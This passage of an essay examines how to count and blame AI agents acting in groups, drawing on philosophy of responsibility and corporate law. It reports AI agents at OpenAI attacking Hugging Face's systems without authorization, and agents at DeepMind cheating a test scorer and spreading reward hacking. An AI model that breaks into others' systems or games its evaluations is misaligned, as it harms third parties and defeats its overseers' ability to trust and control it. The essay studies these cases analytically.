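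Rao makes a subtler case for treating the group as one system. One agent might write down a hypothesis, another might change its plans after reading it, and a third might inherit a summary without repeating the work. We can call their messages communication between individuals, but if we take the whole group as the unit, they look like its internal state, much as a mathematician's scratch notes are part of how they think. Rao suggests testing whether a piece of text has this role by changing only that text and seeing whether later actions change.

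The board would probably pass this test, since a mistaken theory about the scorer posted there shaped days of work. Letters between two friends would pass too, but we don't usually conclude that the friends are one thinker. That conclusion would require the group to treat the messages as its own thoughts. The OpenAI agents often trusted the board in this way, but they sometimes had reason to distrust this shared memory. They worried about impostors and signed messages to prove who had written them, and one agent considered keeping a discovery from the rest.

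### How to count copies

Lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask how many agents there are in such a group. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The user's network then turns out to have been using a defence contractor's network without permission. They distinguish thin identity, which connects each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it, from thick identity, which picks out lasting units with coherent goals of their own. The law needs thick identity to influence AI agents directly, because a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals.

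| What counts as one agent | Hugging Face attack | DeepMind run |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 2 | 1 |
| A single run of the model | About 700 | 100 |
| A coherent set of goals | Unclear, since agents had their own tasks but often put the group first | At least 2, since cheats and whistleblowers worked against each other |

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses rival answers to this question. Register asks which AI systems might deserve moral concern, and gives weight to coherent desires or values. Birch asks which could be conscious, and thinks the only plausible candidates are a physical implementation of a model and a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token of text. If each forward pass is a candidate, each of the 700 agents would contain an enormous number of them. Register's and Birch's counts need not match, because they ask about different properties.

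Counting agents in more than one way helps to predict their behaviour. We can learn what a fresh copy is inclined to do from the weights, and what a particular copy knows and has promised from the history of its run. Anyone who treated the DeepMind group as one agent because its members shared a set of weights would have missed that some of them were whistleblowers.

Arbel and colleagues propose letting AI agents sort themselves into units through companies that humans own and the agents run. These companies would hold money and computing power, so the agents in charge would have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. This might work for businesses that last for years, but the OpenAI agents had only days, owned nothing, and gave valuable information to strangers within hours of meeting them.

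### A group agent or a swarm?

The OpenAI agents came closer to being a group agent than the DeepMind agents did. They shared a view of how the test worked, a goal of getting past it, and the means to act. They could also correct a shared belief. When their workspaces kept restarting, one agent blamed memory errors, others reported cases that this didn't explain, and the group dropped the idea. Rao concludes that the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some degree organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an independent final goal.

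The record lacks evidence that the board as a whole settled on plans and kept to them. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack after hearing of a breakthrough, but they made no collective decision to do so. In the early hours of 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. A group with stable posts might have replaced the coordinators, but this wasn't a fair test because so many other members had stopped too. Another agent did take on a coordinating role the next day. The record alone can't settle the question, because the predictive test requires experiments.

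The DeepMind agents had no common position on cheating and no way of reaching one. Swarm dynamics describes them better, because the library worked like a pheromone trail and each accepted fake drew in more agents. Swarm dynamics also seems to describe how the OpenAI attack grew. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours, and most of those that joined in the busiest hour had no assignment.

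But a steep rise isn't proof that agents copied one another. If hundreds of agents want the same information and all learn at once where it might be, they may all go after it even if each ignores what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, including some where every agent had six neighbours. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so contagion can't explain every case. Swarm dynamics also does little to explain the OpenAI agents' vetoes, file owners and recruiters, which depended on agents understanding what others had asked of them.

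### An act of OpenAI?

OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, attributes the attack to an "automated agent collective" acting without authorization. Others see OpenAI itself as the actor. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who compared OpenAI's announcement to what he would have had to do if he had committed the hack himself. Rao reports a related criticism from the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that calling the agents "rogue" can obscure badly specified goals and badly secured systems.

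On French's account, running the tests was plausibly an act of OpenAI, but attacking Hugging Face was not, because the attack was neither a company decision nor in line with company policy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their tasks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently learned of the attack only when Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents' shared memory therefore did not count as the company's memory. This does not settle whether OpenAI is liable for what it failed to notice.

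OpenAI could still end the tests, which no agent could do. In the earlier wiki incident, the agents' activity fell sharply a day after the company found out, probably because OpenAI intervened. The agents that refused to join the Hugging Face attack had no such effect, since none of them told anyone at OpenAI. The company's choices explain why so many agents were running with such tasks and such weak barriers between them, but we need the agents' own messages to explain why PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes or why one agent vetoed an email.

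## Responsibility when no one was in control

The attack on Hugging Face harmed the company, but it is hard to name anyone who both foresaw and steered it. OpenAI's staff started the agents without planning an attack, and each agent controlled only a small part of what the group did. We normally excuse people for results they could neither foresee nor control. If we apply that rule strictly to acts that continue through other people, rules or machines, we may excuse everyone.

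### Many hands, gaps and voids

Suppose a county replaces its evacuation plan with software that learns from past fires which district to evacuate, and one night the software evacuates the wrong district. We might find no one to blame, for any of several different reasons.

When dozens of engineers, officials and contractors work on a piece of software, nobody may be able to tell whose contribution mattered. The political scientist Dennis Thompson, writing about governments in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, quote his remark that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" when so many officials contribute. Some of these people may still be responsible, even if we can't identify them.

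Or perhaps the software picked up a pattern that neither its makers nor the county could have predicted. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their makers and operators no longer control the machines enough to be fairly blamed for what they do. This gap can arise even with one maker and one machine.

It is also possible that everyone did as well as they could with what they knew. That would be a responsibility void, which Pettit called the problem of "no hands", and even a perfect record of events wouldn't identify a culprit. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) notes that writers often use "gap" and "void" for the same thing. This makes it easy to mistake a failure to find the culprits for proof that there are none.

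Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought Thompson and Pettit had both reached their conclusions too quickly. To judge whether they had, we need to know what makes an individual responsible for something that many people brought about.

### Degrees of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, none of the eleven voters could have changed the result alone. Given how the others voted, each voter's influence was zero, yet the candidate won because of their votes. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how far the situation was from one in which a given voter would have decided the result:

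degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's own choice decides the outcome. If the person was not a cause of the outcome at all, the degree is 0.

| Vote | k | Each winning voter's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

In the 11–0 case, a voter would be decisive only if five of the others switched sides, making the vote 6–5.

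These degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to a little less than 2 in the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also depend on which changes we allow. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter may split his votes, the second has a degree of 1/2, because a 500–500 split would make the second voter decisive. If the first must cast all 1,000 the same way, the second can never be decisive and has a degree of 0.

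Chockler and Halpern don't claim that their formula measures guilt. They say that they deliberately left out people's intentions and alternatives, and that moral questions seem to need both. As a measure of guilt, the formula would give strange results. Someone who poisons a glass alone has a degree of responsibility of 1. If ten people each put a fatal dose into the same glass, each has a degree of 1/10, so a poisoner could lower her degree by recruiting nine others to do the same.

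They do take account of what people know, in a separate measure called the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility that someone should expect her act to have, given what she knows or, in some legal contexts, ought to know. Imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and nobody knows who it is. After they fire, the one with the bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of being the killer.

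On this approach, foresight is a matter of degree, which weakens Matthias's argument. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into someone else's system. The chance that at least one will do so is about 63%. The company can't predict which agent will do it or whom it will attack, but it can foresee that a break-in is likely, and it can decide whether to start the agents. Real agents running on the same model won't be independent, so the actual chance may be lower, though many may then misbehave at once. The kind of gap Matthias describes remains only if the makers couldn't reasonably have known that this sort of harm was possible.

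### When nobody could have done better

Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions. She must be able to plan and to tell right from wrong, she must have contributed causally to the outcome, and she must have had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. A sleepwalker who makes a mess fails the first condition. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking her life fails the third.

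The causal condition uses a test from legal theory. An act is a cause of a result if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. In an 11–0 majority vote, any six votes are sufficient and any five are not, so each of the eleven votes is a cause.

The avoidance condition requires only that a person had an option that was less likely to contribute to the outcome, even if she couldn't have prevented it. Each of the eleven voters could have voted the other way, so all of them are responsible for the result even though none could have changed it.

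Responsibility voids can still occur. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. They go to different places and miss each other. Each had an even chance of missing the other at either place, so neither had a better option, and neither is responsible for the failure to meet.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* uses a stricter standard, on which someone is responsible only if she could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. In its main example, three factories each have to dump a portion of pollutant into a lake, and two portions in the same lake kill the fish. If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can rule out the other two picking the same lake, so none can guarantee that the fish survive and nobody is responsible if they die.

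If the factories choose one after another, a later factory can sometimes see how to save the fish, and it is responsible if it doesn't save them. But some sequences leave nobody responsible. Suppose the last factory can use only lakes B and C, and the first two factories have already put one portion into each. The last factory's choice no longer matters, and neither of the first two could have been sure that those after it would choose well.

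So how often voids occur depends largely on how much control responsibility requires. The stricter standard seems to require too much. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian couldn't have guaranteed the pedestrian's survival by staying at home, since another car might have hit him, but we still blame the driver. If being able to lower the risk is enough, the clerk, the engineers and the officials will usually have had a safer option, and the puzzle about amplified acts mostly disappears.

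### Which rules leave voids?

Pettit's main example of a responsibility void was the discursive dilemma. If the three worker-owners follow the majority view on each reason and sacrifice their pay rise for the safety guard, each can point out that they opposed the sacrifice.

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) reports Braham and van Hees's reply that each voter in such a case could have made the decision less likely by voting "no" on every question. If it is acceptable to vote against one's real opinion, everyone who didn't do so is responsible. This may be fair to shareholders or politicians, who often vote strategically, but it is harder to accept for judges, who have a duty to answer each question honestly. If lying isn't a reasonable option for them, then once again no one is responsible for the decision.

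Duijf and Van De Putte then proved that when people may vote untruthfully, no voids can arise if the decision rule is monotonic. Roughly, a rule is monotonic if a "yes" on any given question always pushes the decision in the same direction. The workers' rule is monotonic because accepting a reason for the sacrifice can never make the sacrifice less likely.

An invented example shows what can happen under other rules. A county has three fire stations, and the three members of its board, A, B and C, vote on each station separately. If all three stay open, the money will run out by summer and they will all have to shut. Closing all three now would also leave the county without fire cover. A votes to keep stations 1 and 2, B to keep 1 and 3, and C to keep 2 and 3. Each station gets two of the three votes, so all three stay open and the money runs out.

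Suppose each member voted without knowing the others' views and thought each of the others' votes was equally likely to go either way. Voting to keep two stations then carried a 19% risk of leaving the county without cover. Voting to keep all three, or none, carried a 44% risk, and voting to keep one was no better than voting to keep two. Nobody had a safer vote, so by Braham and van Hees's conditions nobody is responsible for the result.

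The county could easily have avoided this by limiting the board to two stations, but somebody chose not to. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) studies who is responsible when a harm has nobody responsible for it. Often the managers have failed to assign tasks so that someone is accountable. If they had no way to do so, the leadership may have failed to define the managers' roles properly. The paper proves that in games where people move in turn, this gap in responsibility always disappears at a high enough level. With only two players, such games have no gap even at the first level. The two friends don't contradict this, because they chose without seeing each other's choice. If one had gone first and the other had known where, the second could have followed.

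Being responsible for a gap is different from being responsible for the harm. Whoever forgot to limit the number of stations made it possible for the board to fail blamelessly, but didn't vote to keep all three open. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins also separates moral responsibility for what has happened from prospective responsibility, which concerns what someone ought to do in future. Even if nobody is to blame for this year's vote, the board has a duty to change the rule before the next one.

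A drawback of rules that exclude voids is that they can fragment responsibility, making different people responsible for different features of the same result. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures in which no one person can force every outcome, we can rule out voids only by allowing this fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee of economists chooses between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory (the study of collective decisions), and Charlie, who works on statistics in economics. The vote is tied, and the chairman breaks the tie in favour of Ben.

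| Voted for | Responsible for hiring a social choice theorist? | Responsible for hiring a man? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben (the chairman) | Yes | Yes |
| Alice | Yes | No |
| Charlie | No | Yes |

The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie that let Ben win, and could have made hiring a theorist less likely by voting for Charlie. But voting for Alice was the best way to avoid hiring another man. This allocation of responsibility looks fair. It also means that who is to blame may depend on which part of the decision someone objects to.

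### Blaming the group

If individuals can't answer for all of a harm, perhaps the group should answer for the rest. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, builds on his work with Pettit to give three conditions that anything must meet before we can hold it responsible:

1. Moral agency: it has goals and beliefs that guide its actions, and it can judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgement.
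2. Relevant information: it has the information needed to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
3. Free choice: it has the freedom and control needed to make its own choices.

A company could meet the first condition through procedures such as an ethics committee, if they actually affect what it does. It can gather information at least as well as a person can. Free choice requires the same alternatives and causal control as free will does on List's account. None of these conditions depends on there being a responsibility void.

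Critics suspect that people who believe in group responsibility started with the wish to blame someone and then invented an agent to blame. The simplest argument for group responsibility does make this mistake: if only individuals are responsible, there can be responsibility gaps; such gaps are undesirable; so groups must be responsible too. List himself rejects this argument. It may be an unfortunate fact that nobody is responsible for some harms. If an unforeseeable mix of pedestrian traffic causes a stampede that injures people, and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, we should treat it like a natural disaster. The crowd can't be blamed either, since it meets none of the three conditions.

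Duijf suggested to List that responsibility gaps give us some reason to change our theory of responsibility, but not necessarily by adding group agents. We could also weaken the conditions for holding individuals responsible, as Braham and van Hees in effect do when they require only that a person had a safer option. This seems the better place to start because we don't have to settle whether groups are agents.

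Another worry is that managers could escape blame when their company is found guilty. List replies that individuals remain responsible for the parts they knowingly and voluntarily played. Some carry out the group's decisions, some authorise them as directors, owners or regulators, and some design the organisation. Blaming the company doesn't reduce their blame. That answers the objection in principle, but prosecutors have limited time and companies have money, so prosecutors may find it easier to accept a large fine than to find out who did what.

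List also denies that a group's responsibility is just the sum of its members' responsibilities. He compares the group with a person, whose muscles contribute to her actions without being the agents of those actions. The comparison can persuade only someone who already accepts that the group is an agent, which Velasquez and Ludwig do not.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have made sure they were closed had gone to the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and assumed someone had shut them.

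The official inquiry found fault with all three men, so this was not a void. But their mistakes were ordinary, and a better-run company would have caught them. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had refused. List quotes the verdict that the operator, Townsend Thoresen, was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

The company seems to meet his three conditions. It had directors who could weigh safety against cost, it had received the captains' warnings, and it was free to fit the lights, as it did on its other ships of the same type within days of the disaster. An opponent of group agency could say that particular managers received those warnings and ignored them, and that referring to the company explains nothing more. However, no single manager's decision explains the sleeping crewman, the unclear duties and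 the missing lights together.

List suggests that society could prevent such cases by licensing powerful organisations only if they can show they are fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company really lacked the procedures that responsibility requires, it should never have been licensed to carry passengers. The demand is sensible even if groups aren't agents, because the same procedures would make it clearer which people were supposed to act.

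### How courts attribute acts to companies

Courts have to decide whose acts and knowledge count as a company's, and they have developed several rules for doing so.

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If a delivery driver on his round carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer is liable even if it chose, trained and supervised him well. The rule gives the victim someone who can pay and gives the employer a reason to prevent accidents, without implying that the employer itself did anything wrong. Federal courts in the United States apply a similar rule to many crimes.

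English courts have traditionally convicted a company of a serious crime only if they could find a guilty person senior enough to count as its "directing mind". In a leading case from the early 1970s, a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop's manager had failed to check what was on the shelves. The House of Lords decided that the manager was not part of Tesco's directing mind, so his failure did not count as the company's.

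This test is much harder on small firms than on large ones, because the owner of a firm with one van makes most of its decisions personally, while the directors of a large company leave most decisions to people below them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looks for guilt among those with formal authority, even when other people hold the real authority.

The prosecution over the ferry also failed because of this test. The judge accepted that a company could in principle be guilty of manslaughter, but in 1990 he ordered the jury to acquit this one because the prosecution couldn't prove the crime against anyone who counted as the company's directing mind. He refused to combine several people's lesser failings into one serious crime by the company.

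American courts have been more willing to combine employees' states of mind, at least for knowledge. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew enough to see that a report was due. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability by dividing up its work so that nobody knew too much. Combining knowledge makes sense because employees can share what they know and a company can set up ways for them to do so. Intentions can't be combined in this way, because several innocent intentions don't add up to a guilty one.

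Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. The way senior management ran or organised those activities must be a substantial element of the breach, but prosecutors no longer have to find one senior person who is guilty of manslaughter. The court judges how people arranged the work, which is what went wrong on the ferry, and doesn't have to decide whether the organisation has a mind.

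Since the end of 2023, a UK organisation has been liable for an economic crime, such as fraud, when a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on the part they play in running a substantial part of the business, not on their title, so the rule covers more people than the directing-mind test did and reflects real authority more closely. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed the same rule for all crimes. The rule still requires one guilty manager, so it wouldn't make an organisation liable if everybody was only a little careless.

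### Who answers for AI agents

A California law known as AB 316 stops companies that use AI agents from defending themselves in court by saying that the agents caused harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. It doesn't make anyone liable, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

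Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that the law is clearest when there is one developer, one system and one user. Suppose company X's agent passes part of a task to company Y's agent, which calls on company Z's, and the way the three agents interact causes harm. None of the companies can blame the AI, but the law doesn't determine which of them must pay. No one chose that combination of agents, and the user may not even know that Z was involved.

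In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) examine how existing law might fill this gap. Courts can treat software as a product, in which case everyone in the supply chain may be liable for a defect, however careful they were. Or they can treat it as a service and ask whether people took reasonable care. Gabison and Xian expect AI agents to look more like services as they become more autonomous. A business could then be liable for failing to supervise an agent, or for choosing an unsuitable one, as an employer can be for negligent hiring. The business might also be vicariously liable if it has enough control over the agent.

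In 2023 a New York court punished two lawyers and their firm. The lawyers had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and they defended those cases when challenged. OpenAI bore no responsibility, because it was the lawyers who had a duty to give the court accurate information. Responsibility was easy to assign because a person had read and signed what the system wrote.

When many agents contribute to a harm, a court could divide the damages according to how much each supplier contributed. Gabison and Xian note that courts dislike doing this because the contributions are hard to estimate. When courts can't separate the causes, they tend to hold every party liable for the whole. Suppose the three companies in Srinivasan's example cause $900,000 of damage and Z is bankrupt. If each owes only a third, the victim gets $600,000. If each owes the whole, the victim can collect $900,000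 from X, which then has to recover what it can from Y. Liability for the whole protects victims of a many-hands problem, but a company may pay for mistakes it didn't make and couldn't have prevented.

Courts could also decide that groups of AI agents are so risky that whoever uses them must pay for any harm, even if the user wasn't negligent. Legislators could instead put the main liability on the company whose agent coordinates the others. Gabison and Xian warn that if only that company is liable, the suppliers of the other agents will have little reason to improve their products. They draw on a common principle in the economics of law, which puts liability on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply.

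### Who can act on which risk

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) try to work out who can prevent an accident. They sort groups of AI agents by how much governance the agents share.

| Setting | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's agents for processing claims | That organisation |
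| Several organisations share agreed rules | A marketplace where firms' agents trade | Each firm for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system |
| Nobody governs the whole | Agents that meet strangers' agents on the open internet | Nobody alone; participants can adopt common standards and build shared infrastructure |

An organisation can move from one setting to another without noticing. If a customer starts using an AI agent to deal with a company's chatbot, the company no longer governs all the agents in the conversation. Reid and colleagues find some risks that no existing actor is responsible for managing, and they describe these gaps without recommending particular laws. A government can close such gaps by giving someone the job of preventing future harm, before there is any harm to blame anyone for.

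Even inside one organisation, it can be hard to say which agent was at fault. In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. A second agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office, as travellers usually are, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead of writing free text, the second agent sees the blank fields and asks about them. The form also leaves a record of what was missing and who had to supply it.

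Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent. They also recommend recording both the messages an agent received and what it inferred from each one. Srinivasan would go further and require a record of every handoff between agents and a way to trace each agent to its developer. Such records would help with the problem of many hands, but they can't resolve a true responsibility void. In the fire-station case, the minutes would show exactly how each board member voted, but they wouldn't change the fact that no member had a safer vote available.

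A second agent that checks the first may not help much if the two make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that relies on such a check can't assume it has taken reasonable care, especially if both agents run on the same model.

### Legal agency without moral agency

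Fourie considers giving advanced AI systems the kind of legal agency that companies have, without first deciding whether the systems are moral agents. The law might then hold a system liable for its own actions. Fourie has in mind systems that act autonomously for a long time, are hard to detect, and do things we can't adequately trace to any human decision.

Fourie presents this as an extra layer of accountability that does not replace the responsibility of developers, owners and users. That condition matters because a company could otherwise assign its riskiest work to a system that owns nothing. If a court ordered the system to pay $900,000, the victim would get no money and the company would keep its profits. Lawmakers could require each system to hold insurance or a reserve fund, but a human or a company would have to provide the money, and the law could hold them liable directly.

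Punishment is also difficult. Fourie leaves open how a system could bear duties, what rights it should have and how a court would enforce a penalty. Kolt's doubts about deterring AI agents apply here too, and Reid and colleagues add that the agents' identities are short-lived. An AI agent whose run ends before a court rules has no reason to care about the judgment, but the people who decide whether to start the next run do.
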